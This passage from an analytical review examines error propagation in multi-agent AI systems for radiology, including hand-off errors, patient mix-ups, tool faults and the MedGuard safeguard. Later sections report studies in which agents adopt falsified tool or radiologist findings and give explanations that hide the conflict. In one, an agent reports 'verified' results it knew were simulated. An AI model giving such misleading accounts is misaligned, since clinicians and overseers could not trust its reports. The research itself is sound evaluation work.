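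It does this with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and phrases as lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. If *I* is the list for the new image and *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ are the lists for phrases describing the three image types, the system chooses

$$D = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,2,3\}} \frac{I \cdot M_i}{\lVert I \rVert\, \lVert M_i \rVert}$$

The fraction measures how closely the image matches each phrase, and the system picks the best match. It has no "none of these" option, so it labels even an X-ray of the abdomen as chest, teeth or knee.

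If the system chooses chest, the chest classifier will probably return valid scores, as it would for a mislabelled old X-ray, and the resulting text wouldn't show that the classifier had processed the wrong part of the body. The system would catch some of these mistakes if it rejected images below a minimum level of similarity. Zhao and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy only on chest X-rays, so their results don't show how often the system chooses the right image type.

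ChatCAD+ also shows that improving a report's wording can reduce its accuracy. To make the reports sound more like a radiologist's, the system finds three old reports that mention similar diseases and gives them to the LLM as models of style. On 1,000 test cases, the new reports resembled real ones more closely than ChatCAD's did, but average recall fell from 0.603 to 0.429. For consolidation, it fell from 0.441 to 0.129. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this loss of accuracy. A report-writing system that imitates a hospital's house style could likewise produce reports that read better but omit more findings.

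### From a mask to a measurement

A segmentation mask needs a different conversion because it contains positions rather than scores. On an X-ray, a program can calculate the mask's area by multiplying the number of pixels by the area of one pixel. If the mask of the invented patient's effusion has 60,000 pixels, each 0.2 mm wide and high, the mask covers 24 cm². This is the area of the effusion's shadow, and it doesn't give the amount of fluid because an ordinary X-ray doesn't record depth.

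CT and MRI scans consist of slices, so their masks are three-dimensional. The units are voxels, small boxes with a width, a height and a depth, and the volume is

$$V = N \cdot \Delta x \cdot \Delta y \cdot \Delta z$$

where *N* is the number of voxels in the mask and the other terms are the dimensions of one voxel. The accuracy of the result depends on thin slices, which, according to *Evolution and implementation of radiographic response criteria in neuro-oncology* (2023), most hospitals had only recently adopted as standard. With thick slices, the edge of a tumour can lie anywhere within several millimetres.

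A single volume leaves out the tumour's shape, its position and how uncertain its edge is. Many segmentation models give each voxel a probability of being tumour, then include every voxel above a cut-off. A tumour with a sharp boundary and one that fades into the surrounding tissue can therefore both reach the orchestrator as "12.4 cm³".

### From a measurement to a treatment category

Cancer specialists compare measurements over time to judge whether a treatment is working. For most solid tumours they use a guideline called RECIST, which adds up the diameters of up to five chosen tumours. *LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main categories. A 30% decrease in the total from the first scan is a partial response, and the disappearance of all tumours is a complete response. An increase of at least 20% and 5 mm from the smallest total so far is progression,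 as is a new tumour or clear growth elsewhere. Everything else is stable disease.

The text has to include the smallest earlier total. Suppose the total was 50 mm before treatment, fell to 30 mm and is now 37 mm. It has grown by 7 mm, or 23%, from its smallest value, so the patient has progression. If the orchestrator receives only the first and latest totals, it will calculate a 26% decrease and report stable disease.

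Brain tumours have their own criteria, called RANO, which can use volume. The dataset paper *CFB-GBM v2.0* (2026) counts a decrease of at least 65% as a partial response and an increase of at least 40% as progression. *TRACE* (2026) uses the same limits, and also gives limits for an older method that multiplies two perpendicular diameters: a 50% decrease or a 25% increase. For a round tumour the two sets agree, because volume grows with the cube of the diameter and the product grows with its square:

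$$1.25^{3/2} \approx 1.40 \qquad 0.50^{3/2} \approx 0.35$$

Many brain tumours are irregular, so the two methods can put the same patient in different categories.

A small outlining error can do the same. If a round tumour grows from 10.0 to 13.5 cm³, the increase is 35% and the disease is classed as stable. If the second outline is a quarter of a millimetre too far out all the way round, the measured volume is about 14.2 cm³, an increase of 42%, and the disease is classed as progressing.

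A model that makes the same mistake on both scans can still misjudge how much a tumour has grown. A tumour whose radius grows from 10 to 11.3 mm has gained 44% in volume, which is progression. If the model adds 1 mm to the radius both times, the apparent gain is just under 40% and the disease looks stable. *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026) argues that such systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones, which may average out over several scans. It says a model may behave differently in the presence of blood left after surgery or the effects of steroids.

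Alignment is another source of error. A patient never lies in exactly the same position twice, so software has to match each tumour to its location on the earlier scan. *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that poor alignment can change the assessment of treatment. Rokuss and colleagues describe a case in which the software selected a neighbouring structure 30 mm from the tumour and gave no warning. In another, the mask included a blood vessel, which caused a 9.3 mm error in the tumour's measured diameter, more than the 5 mm of growth that RECIST requires for progression.

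Rokuss and colleagues measured the combined effect of such errors on 56 follow-up scans. They first connected models for detection, alignment and segmentation with fixed rules that accepted every result. This version wrongly reported progression 33 times, often because the detector had missed a tumour on the first scan but found it on the second. The rules counted the tumour as new, and a new tumour means progression whatever the other measurements are. In LesionAgent, an LLM used the same models but compared each apparently new tumour with the same place on the first scan. This system gave the wrong category in 11 of the 56 cases, including two in which it wrongly reported progression.

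LesionAgent leaves the measurements and the final category to an ordinary program. When the LLM assigned the category instead, using the same detected tumours, balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 79%. Balanced accuracy gives each category equal weight, so a system can't score well by calling everyone stable. The comparison used 23 follow-ups from a dataset that Rokuss and colleagues had also used to develop the system's instructions, so the exact figures may overstate the system's accuracy. The result still supports having a program apply fixed rules, especially since an LLM can mishandle even a simple zero. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (2026), agents tested by Erdur, Scholz and colleagues called an empty scan a complete response although the previous scan had been empty too.

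A program still needs the right rule, and published rules differ. The glioma review that warns about systematic errors sets the threshold for progression at 50% growth of the contrast-enhancing part of the tumour, rather than 40%. *Volumetric MRI-based response assessment and prognostic value in newly diagnosed glioblastoma* (2026) took its thresholds from earlier research, giving as its reason that RANO doesn't specify how to measure volume. With identical masks, one system could therefore classify a tumour that has grown by 43% as progressing and another could classify it as stable. A report should always state the measurements, comparison scan and rule behind the category.

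Human readers disagree as well. Rokuss and colleagues cite research in which two radiologists chose the same tumours to measure in only 41% of patients. The neuro-oncology review from 2023 describes a study of brain tumours in which hospital readers and central reviewers had an agreement score of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement makes an automatic system harder to judge, because the reference answer may be wrong. One safeguard is to wait for more evidence. The current version of RANO includes a category of preliminary progression with a protocol for a confirmation scan, according to *RANO 2.0* (2025).

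### Showing the model the image itself

A VLM can take the image directly, which avoids several of these conversions. It isn't limited to five findings or dependent on a cut-off, and it can use details of shape and position that a score or volume omits. This was hardly an option for ChatCAD's developers in December 2023. They told reviewers that the version of GPT-4 that accepted images refused to interpret a chest X-ray, however they phrased the request.

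Later models do answer, but their answers may be wrong. In *The Accuracy of ChatGPT-4o in Interpreting Chest and Abdominal X-Ray Images* (2025), GPT-4o was correct in 69% of 500 cases and in 66% of the chest X-rays. Newer models may well do better. When a VLM reads an image directly and writes "likely effusion", there may be no separate score for a program to check, and "likely" may not correspond to any fixed probability. The VLM can also describe something that isn't there, and other agents in a team may then repeat it.

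Three-dimensional scans are harder to process because a full scan, like a digitised tissue slide, is too large for an LLM's input. Most systems therefore select slices or compress the scan first. Ye and colleagues consider selected slices adequate when they contain all the decisive evidence, but judging the full extent of a tumour or its change over time requires information from the whole scan. If the selection leaves out the slice with a small tumour, the VLM cannot detect the tumour from the images it receives.

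Rokuss and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model. Given images from all of a patient's scans in one prompt, it found only 13% of the tumours in their clinical dataset. It still often named the right treatment category, because most of the patients were stable. Scoring only the category would not have shown how few tumours the model found.

The same LLM did better when it could request particular views and look again. This version reached an F1 score of 36% for finding tumours without specialised 3D models and 78% with them. The views have coordinates along their edges, so the LLM can identify a suspicious spot and tell a segmentation model where to outline it. The LLM uses the picture to judge whether the outline makes sense, while the program keeps the exact measurement. This combination seems more promising than relying on text or images alone. However, on 436 screening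 CT scans, LesionAgent found 67% of lung nodules, compared with 83% for radiologists, and most of the nodules it missed were small.

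## What is lost or changed when one component hands over to another

The invented case has eight hand-offs. Even if the classifier scores the X-ray correctly and the report writer follows its instructions, the report will be wrong if a date, a unit or a patient number disappears or changes between them.

### Four kinds of error

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs of LLM agents working in teams and labelled the errors in messages between agents. Agreement among the annotators was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The published examples come from school mathematics and programming, not medicine, so the percentages could be quite different in a hospital. The four types of error still apply to the invented case with little adjustment.

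The most common type, at 36.8%, is corrupted content, where a wrong value or fact enters a message and later agents treat it as true. In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated the quarter from the whole book and passed on "50 pages left" instead of 60. In the invented case, the small program might measure the shadow of the effusion as 24 cm², and the orchestrator might pass this on as 24 ml, turning an area into a volume. That is far too little fluid to explain the patient's breathlessness.

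Missing data accounts for 29.1%. A message leaves out something the next agent needs, so that agent has to guess. The omission can be a score below a cut-off or a whole fact. If the record-retrieval agent's summary mentions the heart failure but not the drug the patient stopped taking three weeks ago, the report writer can't identify a likely cause of her symptoms.

*PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in electronic health records, describes an agent that retrieved the diagnosis code for a patient's adrenal disorder but left it out of its output. The agent then concluded from a raised renin level that the patient had Addison's disease, and recommended fludrocortisone. The patient had a different form of adrenal failure that doesn't call for this drug. Fludrocortisone can cause high blood pressure and fluid overload.

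Data can also go missing before an agent receives it. Many hospital systems exchange records in a standard format called FHIR. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that one malformed parameter in an agent's search can return an empty result with no error message. In the invented case, the record-retrieval agent might then report that there is no earlier X-ray, and the orchestrator couldn't tell whether the search had failed or the patient had never had one.

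Drifting reference (27.3%) means that two agents use the same word or symbol for different things. In one log, an agent was calculating how many Easter eggs two people had found over two rounds. It stopped noting which round each number belonged to and ended up subtracting 20 from the wrong person's total. The phrase "latest measurement" could cause a similar error in the invented case. The system measures the new X-ray first and the fourteen-month-old one second, so its latest measurement comes from the older X-ray. A report writer that receives the number with only this label may well attach it to the wrong X-ray.

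The remaining 6.8% are tasks given to a component that can't do them. In one log, an agent playing an economist had to say how much a tree had grown, and answered "2 years". In the invented case, the orchestrator might ask the report writer, which receives only text, whether the shadow looks more like fluid or scar tissue. A classifier given a task outside its range may return an error, but an LLM will often write a plausible answer anyway.

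### Wrong patient, wrong X-ray

When a reference drifts from one patient or X-ray to another, the consequences can be particularly serious. Hospital staff make this mistake too. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a man who lost a healthy kidney because he shared a name with a patient scheduled for the operation. In another case, a team let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened somebody else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a national survey of Swiss physicians, 65 reports concerned errors in selecting or managing patient records. One physician had clicked on a new patient's name and only later realised that the previous patient's record was still open.

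The evidence so far suggests that agents are no more careful than a hurried doctor, though in principle they could be. The main study is *Clinical agents fail silently on patient identity* (2026) by Klang, Glicksberg and colleagues. *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, which appears to be its preprint, describes the design. The researchers built a simulated record system from real emergency department data and told agents to copy diagnosis codes from the header of a visit into a patient's record, to test whether they would notice when the patient's identity didn't match.

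*Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, reports that the agents copied the codes accurately but wrote them into the wrong patients' records. When a record number differed by a single digit, they missed the change in nearly all cases, though a simple program can do this check perfectly. The review gives no exact rate. These agents would have scored well on a test that checked only the codes. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* to argue that an early identity error can affect every later action, so developers need to test each step as well as the final answer.

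In the invented case, checking the patient's number won't catch a swap of the old and new measurements, because both X-rays belong to the same woman. If the effusion covers 9 cm² on the older X-ray and 24 cm² on the new one, a draft based on the swapped measurements will say that it has shrunk by more than half. A doctor who reads this next to the note about the abandoned drug might reasonably conclude that the patient is doing fine without it.

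*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that agents are much worse at picking the right hospital stay or examination than the right patient. It gave agents 126 data-analysis tasks based on real, anonymised hospital records, including notes, heart tracings and chest X-rays. The records keep their original dates and numbers, but some X-rays lack the number of the hospital stay they belong to, so the agent has to work out which stay it was, for example by comparing dates.

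For part of the analysis, Zhu and colleagues put 1,010 attempts through a fixed sequence of checks, starting with whether the required files were complete, then whether the agent had used the right patient, then whether it had linked the evidence to the right stay or examination. The agent passed the patient check in 89.0% of attempts but also passed the next check in only 5.8%, so about 840 attempts had the right patient but the wrong stay or examination.

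This is a large drop, but it probably overstates the problem for an ordinary case, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately favoured tasks that earlier agents had found difficult, and these 1,010 attempts exclude the strongest agent in their study. That agent gave 68 correct final answers, but only 37 of them came with work that passed every check. On one type of task, the agents in the detailed analysis answered correctly 91.7% of the time but never produced a fully valid workflow.

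Agents tested on another benchmark, *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), showed the same weakness. When answering questions about hospital visits, they often counted every visit instead of only the inpatient stays, or failed to distinguish the current stay from past ones. The invented case has only two X-rays, but a patient with a long illness may have dozens, sometimes several from the same day, which the date alone can't tell apart. Every score or measurement therefore has to carry the number of the examination it came from.

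### The arithmetic of a chain

Small error rates add up over a chain of hand-offs, just as they do over a series of tool calls. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

With eight steps, the figure falls to about 66%. For a chain of eight to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

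Without the assumption of independence, the formula for *n* steps is

$$P(\text{all right}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{step } k \text{ right} \mid \text{all earlier steps right})$$

and the simple calculation assumes that every factor equals the accuracy of that component in its own test. Developers usually test a component with clean, complete inputs. In a chain, the same component receives whatever the previous one passes on, such as a summary that is accurate but leaves out a date. If the first step is right 95% of the time but the other four manage only 90% with the inputs they actually get, the chain is right in about 62% of cases.

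Later steps may reuse an earlier error. If the orchestrator labels an old X-ray as new, the classifier can score it, the segmentation model can outline it and the report writer can describe the results, all correctly. The wrong label then produces several wrong statements that seem to confirm each other. A developer who checks these three components separately would not find the mistake, because each works properly.

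Other effects make a chain more accurate than the simple calculation suggests. A later step may correct an earlier error, for instance if the report writer detects a wrong unit in a measurement and requests the measurement again. If the chain corrects half of its errors before the report is finished, each step spoils only 2.5% of cases, and about 88% of reports are correct. Errors may also cluster in the same patients. In the extreme case, where all five components fail on the same 5% of X-rays, the chain is right 95% of the time, but in the other 5% no component produces a correct result that could expose the errors.

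The result therefore depends heavily on how often later steps repair errors, and how often they merely pass them on.

### How far an error travels

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The tasks were mostly web research and programming, not medicine. For each run, they recorded where the first fatal error entered, where the failure became visible, whether anything in between contradicted the error, and what the agents did about it.

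Errors usually occurred early. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap before the failure became visible was 5.5 steps; measured as a share of the run, it was 67%. Scaled to the invented case, the error would occur around the second hand-off, when the orchestrator sends the new X-ray to the classifier, and the failure would become visible near the end, when the report writer drafts its text. The gap is long partly because a failure counts as visible only when the system gives a wrong final output or the run ends. But this is also roughly when a clinician would first have a chance to notice it.

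When an agent made up a fact, the failure typically appeared 5 steps later, compared with a median of 8.5 steps when it misread or dropped a result it had received, although the second figure comes from only ten runs. Misread results are a particular worry in medical imaging because so much of the work is interpreting other models' output.

The agents often had what they needed to correct the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on without acting on it. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

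Changing the plan didn't help much either. In 34 runs the agents responded, usually by retrying or making a new plan. No response fully removed the error, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind the old one. In the invented case, an orchestrator might detect that the report doesn't make sense and rerun the segmentation model on the same mislabelled X-ray.

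These figures can't show how often agents correct early errors, because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs. A run in which an agent fixed an error would probably have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. Some of the failed runs also contain successful repairs. Human annotators had previously marked the step they considered decisive in each run, and in 11 runs this step came before the error that Wang, Wen and colleagues identified. In most of these 11, the marked step was a real error that the agents later fixed, and a different error caused the failure. An LLM did the new annotation, without a human check of its agreement. It placed the error within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs, which reasonably supports the finding that errors start early, but not the exact percentages.

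In the study's 95 failed runs, only 11 errors began in the messages and shared records that agents use to coordinate. In ten of those, a manager agent had given its team a garbled version of the task or a different task altogether. In 40 runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. These counts raise doubts about Lin and colleagues' claim that hand-offs cause most failures of agent teams.

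The two findings are compatible because the studies count different things. If an agent gets a sum wrong and sends the result to another agent, Lin and colleagues count a corrupted message, while Wang, Wen and colleagues count an error by the first agent. The percentages for the four types are therefore better evidence of where a system could stop an error than of where errors begin. Both are useful to a hospital, but improving hand-offs doesn't remove the need for better components.

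### Asking a question at the hand-off

When one doctor hands a patient over to another, the second doctor can ask which X-ray the first one means. Structured hand-offs build in such checks, for example by having the receiver repeat the main points back. The report writer in the invented case can't ask questions, so it writes a draft from the text it receives, even if details are missing.

Lin and colleagues drew on research on human teamwork to design a remedy called AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message before the next agent receives it. It decides whether the message needs clarifying and, if so, which of the two agents to ask and what to ask. In the example with the book, AgentAsk asked whether the quarter referred to the pages left after Monday, and the agent corrected its answer to 60. In the invented case, it could ask the orchestrator, "Which X-ray does the 24 cm²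 come from, and when was it taken?"

A system that questioned every message would be slow and expensive, so AgentAsk has to learn when to keep quiet. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate the questions of a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward or penalty for each decision. The main part of the reward at hand-off *t* is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it asks and needs no further question} \\ -1 & \text{if it asks and has to ask again} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not ask} \end{cases}$$

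A second term penalises too many questions in a short stretch, a third rewards the correct format, and a final reward depends on whether the whole team gets the right answer. When Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk with the full set, it reached 83.55% accuracy on a programming benchmark, compared with 79.66% when they rewarded only the final answer. The version trained only on the final answer was also slower and had a higher extra cost.

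AgentAsk raised average accuracy by between 3.29 and 3.45 percentage points when it was added to four existing multi-agent systems and tested on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The original systems got about 20% of answers wrong, so AgentAsk prevented roughly one error in six. With GPT-5 asking the questions, the gain was between 4.40 and 4.69 points, which still left more than three quarters of the errors in place. This fits the evidence that many errors begin inside an agent, where a question about its message may not catch them.

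In the three systems with detailed figures, AgentAsk increased running costs by 3.3% to 9.7% and running time by 3% to 19%. The abstract gives both increases as less than 10%, which is true of the cost but not always of the time. GPT-5 added 18% to 44% to the cost and 21% to 40% to the time. For a report that takes a minute to prepare, a 19% increase is about 11 seconds, so time is unlikely to be a serious obstacle in most hospitals.

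How well a question works depends on the type of error:

| Type of error | Share in the 824 logs | Share in the benchmark tests | Settled with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted content | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Missing data | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Drifting reference | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| Task given to the wrong component | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

Missing data is the easiest to fix, presumably because the sender often has the missing detail and can add it when asked. Drifting references are harder to fix, and they include mix-ups of patients and X-rays, which matter a great deal in medicine. An error counts as "settled" if AgentAsk had no need to ask again, even if the new message was wrong. The two most common error types also rank in a different order in the logs than in the tests, so a hospital would need to examine its own logs before deciding which errors to focus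 on.

In one of the published corrections, a recipe needs 10 cups of water, 16 cups of flour and 8 teaspoons of salt, and the task asks for the combined total. An agent first converted the teaspoons into cups and got about 26.17 cups. After a question from AgentAsk, it added 10, 16 and 8 without converting the units and got 34. Lin and colleagues present this as the repair of a corrupted message, and 34 may well be the answer the puzzle's author wanted. But a system that learned to add quantities in different units would be dangerous with drug doses or tumour measurements, so a hospital would have to retrain and retest AgentAsk on clinical tasks.

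AgentAsk also depends on the accuracy of the agent that answers its questions. If the orchestrator has already labelled the old X-ray as today's, it will probably give today's date when asked, and AgentAsk will let the message through. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that questions can't remove errors caused by flaws in the agents. For dates and patient numbers, a fixed rule about what each message must contain is a better safeguard, as long as an ordinary program enforces it by checking the message against the image file.

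## What agents do when a tool is wrong or fails

A tool can fail visibly, by returning an error message, a partial answer or nothing. It can also return a false result in the same format as a true one. An error message gives the agent a reason to try something else, but a false result does so only if the agent has other evidence to compare it with, such as its own reading of the image or a second tool's output.

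### Faults in the patient record

Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested agents on 255 tasks in a virtual hospital record system. In 60 of the tasks the agent has to write something into a patient's record, and in the rest it only has to find information. A program between the agent and the record system introduces one of six faults:

| Fault | What happens | Runs per agent |
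|---|---|---|
| Interface drift | The system rejects the search term "patient" because it now expects "subject" | 152 |
| Transient failure | The system returns a service error | 255 |
| Stale or incomplete evidence | The agent receives an outdated result | 71 |
| Patient mismatch | The agent receives another patient's results | 104 |
| Provenance conflict | The agent receives a preliminary result that conflicts with the final one | 104 |
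| Ambiguous write | The request times out, and the reply doesn't show whether the system saved the entry | 120 |

Three of these faults produce no error message, but the result's date, patient number or status gives them away.

An agent succeeds only if it gives the correct answer, makes every change the task requires and makes no forbidden change, such as a duplicate order or an entry in another patient's record. Zhan and colleagues assigned the faults before the runs and counted every run, even if the agent never reached the affected call. Otherwise, the results would have covered only runs that went well enough for the agent to reach that call.

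The study covered eight small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. One model ran both with and without a reasoning step, which made nine configurations. On tasks it had solved without faults, each configuration failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults. Large commercial models might cope better, but the study didn't include any.

### How MedGuard checks reads and writes

Zhan and colleagues also built MedGuard, a program that checks tool calls for the agent. When the agent looks up a result, MedGuard fetches it from the authoritative record, collects any further pages, checks that the patient and type of test match the request, and drops anything preliminary. If the request fails, MedGuard retries a limited number of times or looks up the correct search term in the system's public description.

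Writes are harder to check. Suppose the hospital in the invented case lets the orchestrator order a repeat X-ray, and the request times out. If the system did save the order and the orchestrator sends it again, the patient may get two X-rays. If the system didn't save it and the orchestrator moves on, she gets none. The error message is identical in both situations, so MedGuard looks for evidence in the record:

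1. Before the write, it searches the patient's record for equivalent entries.
2. It sends the order.
3. If the reply leaves the outcome unclear, it searches again and compares the two lists.
4. If exactly one new entry has appeared, it treats the order as saved. If there is none, it sends the order once more. If there are several, or the search fails, it treats the outcome as unknown.

MedGuard works well against duplicate entries. In 60 runs, the system saved the entry but the reply timed out. Qwen3-8B with reasoning created 51 duplicates when it followed a simple rule of retrying after every error. With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created any.

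MedGuard raised the success rate under faults by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points on the tasks that each configuration could solve when there were no faults. The next table covers all tasks for five of the models. Its last two columns count the runs with a forbidden change, out of 202 runs in which the task required a write.

| Model | Success without faults | Success with faults | With faults and MedGuard | Forbidden changes without MedGuard | Forbidden changes with MedGuard |
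|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 70.2% | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |

Qwen3.5 and Ministral did better with both faults and MedGuard than with neither, so MedGuard must also prevent some mistakes unrelated to the faults. But Phi, Llama and Qwen3-8B with reasoning made more forbidden changes with MedGuard than without it, although the last of these had the largest gain in success. A hospital that looked only at the success rate would miss this increase in forbidden changes. By helping more writes succeed, MedGuard may also help more wrong ones succeed, since it doesn't check whether an order is a good idea.

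Zhan and colleagues tried having agents make these checks themselves, using a checklist for patient identity, evidence and uncertain writes. Qwen3.5 succeeded in 53.8% of faulty runs with no help, 51.2% with the checklist and 71.8% with MedGuard. Ministral's success rate rose from 49.0% to 59.9% with the checklist, but reached 79.4% with MedGuard. However, on 100 questions from another benchmark, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist for any of the four models tested.

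MedGuard also depends on a saved entry being visible immediately and on nobody else writing to the same record. When Zhan and colleagues hid a saved entry from the next search, all four models they tested failed in all 60 runs. In this situation, MedGuard finds no new entry and, following its rule, sends the order again. When another user added an equivalent entry at the same time, the best result was 60 successes in 120 runs. Both situations are realistic in a hospital, where several people may work on one patient's record and systems can take time to update.

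Another weakness seems easier to fix. In a set of tasks with records from a different source, MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. Qwen3.5 then lacked the information to correct its invalid request, so it kept repeating it. Its successes under faults fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. Forbidden changes also fell, from 12 to zero, which would look like an improvement if nobody counted the orders the agent failed to place.

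### When the result is false but plausible

MedGuard can compare a patient number with the record, but it can't check whether a correctly labelled X-ray shows fluid. An agent that can process the image might detect the tool's error. It might also abandon a correct judgement because the tool's output contradicts it, which is known as a commission error and also happens to clinicians.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a small pilot that tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes/no questions about radiology images. The agent first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave it the opposite of the true finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool it had called or as a radiologist's statement in the conversation, and the agent answered again.

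Only questions that the agent had originally answered correctly counted, so each model's own earlier answer served as the baseline:

| Model | Correct from the image alone | Gave up the answer after the tool's result | Gave up the answer after the radiologist's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

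Opus 5, the strongest of the four by the vendor's own ranking, mostly resisted the tool but not the supposed radiologist. In nine cases it held out against the tool and gave way to the statement, and the reverse never happened. If both versions were equally persuasive, the probability of such a one-sided result would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 \approx 0.004$$

or 0.012 after Roy and colleagues corrected for having compared four models. The difference is therefore unlikely to be chance, even in such a small sample.

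The experiment's design can't show that the models trust people more than machines. The tool's result arrived as structured data, with a field naming a model as the source, after the agent had asked for it. The radiologist's statement arrived unrequested, in ordinary prose, in the part of the conversation where the user writes. A model may defer to the radiologist's statement because it comes from a radiologist, because it comes from the user, or because the model discounts anything in a tool's format. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need two more versions, one with a tool's finding placed in the user's text and one with a radiologist's finding retrieved through a tool. Roy and colleagues say they would run these first if they had a larger budget.

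The agents also had to call the tool to see its claim, and they didn't always do so. Sonnet 5 called it in only 8 of its 15 cases, and the other 7 counted as resistance even though it never saw the claim. It gave up correct answers in 20% of all 15 cases, or 37.5% of the 8 in which it called the tool. Excluding cases without a call made little difference for the other models.

Roy and colleagues had planned to use 251 questions in the pilot but stopped at 20, so its exact percentages don't mean much. Still, the worry for the invented case is that if the record-retrieval agent returns an old radiology report as prose, an orchestrator that can process images might accept a mistake in it more readily than the same mistake from the classifier.

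### What the written explanation leaves out

After each second answer, the agent wrote a one-sentence explanation. When it had given up a correct answer, it almost never mentioned a conflict. The researchers divided these cases into eleven groups by model and type of claim. In ten groups, no explanation mentioned a conflict, and in the eleventh, 2 of 13 did.

Many explanations cited the image as the reason for the new, wrong answer. In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After the radiologist's supposed statement, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" in the same image. A clinician who saw only the second explanation would think the agent had examined the image carefully and reached its own conclusion. Roy and colleagues used another LLM to classify the explanations and did not have a human check its labels, but the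 contradiction in this example is clear from the agent's own words.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study outside medicine, also found that models rarely warned users when they repeated a tool's error. The researchers tested 14 models with a web search, an LLM that summarises documents and a program that runs code, and changed the relevant part of each tool's result to a plausible falsehood. On questions that the models could answer correctly without a tool, they adopted the falsehood in 56.4% of cases with the search, 26.8% with the summaries and 33.5% with the code. The researchers checked for warnings to the user only in the search and code tests, where 4.2% of the answers that repeated a falsehood contained one.

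Full reasoning is available for two of the models. When they adopted a false result from the code tool, their reasoning still mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and the correct value in 64% to 73%. The hospital should therefore log the agent's reasoning as well as its final explanation, where the vendor makes it available, because someone investigating a wrong report might find the right answer there.

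The study also shows that models don't always give tools less weight than statements in the conversation. Six models adopted false calculations in 40.2% of cases when they came from the code tool, but in only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user. In the search test, the source made almost no difference (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user). The comparison is imperfect because the tool and user versions also differed in which tools the models could use, but it's a good reason not to generalize from the radiology pilot about whom agents trust.

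Newer models may still have this problem. Yang and colleagues ran part of the search test on four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, and false search results replaced between 33% and 40% of the answers the models had got right unaided. The test used general factual questions, so the rates may well differ for X-rays.

### Tools that find what isn't there

Researchers planted the falsehoods in these studies, but real tools also produce false results on their own. *MEISSA* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to use medical imaging tools, including those of MedRAX, on a hospital's own computers. In one of the paper's published examples of failure, the question was whether a microscope image contained tissue from the digestive tract. The image showed a fungus. Meissa used a segmentation tool to outline "gastrointestinal tissue", and the tool marked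 121,312 pixels. Meissa treated the size of the marked area as confirmation and answered yes.

A tool that outlines structures named in a phrase marks whatever matches the phrase best, so it may mark an area even when the structure is absent. This happened when the agent Meissa asked about free air in an image that contained none. In another case, a tool that locates named findings drew a box for "tension pneumothorax", a collapsed lung under pressure that needs emergency treatment. Meissa accepted this result over those of two other tools, but the patient had a teratoma, a type of tumour.

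Chen and colleagues write that locating tools return coordinates for any phrase, but in another of their examples the same tool returned nothing, so the problem is common but not universal. Empty results make the problem harder for an agent to handle, because they suggest that the tool can recognise when a finding is absent.

In the invented case, the segmentation model might mark a 9 cm² patch on the woman's X-ray from fourteen months ago even if she had no fluid around her lung then. The draft would then describe a new effusion as a long-standing one that has grown. A hospital can reduce this risk by calling the segmentation model only when the classifier supports the finding. It should also run the segmentation model on X-rays without any effusion to measure how often it marks one and how large the false areas are.

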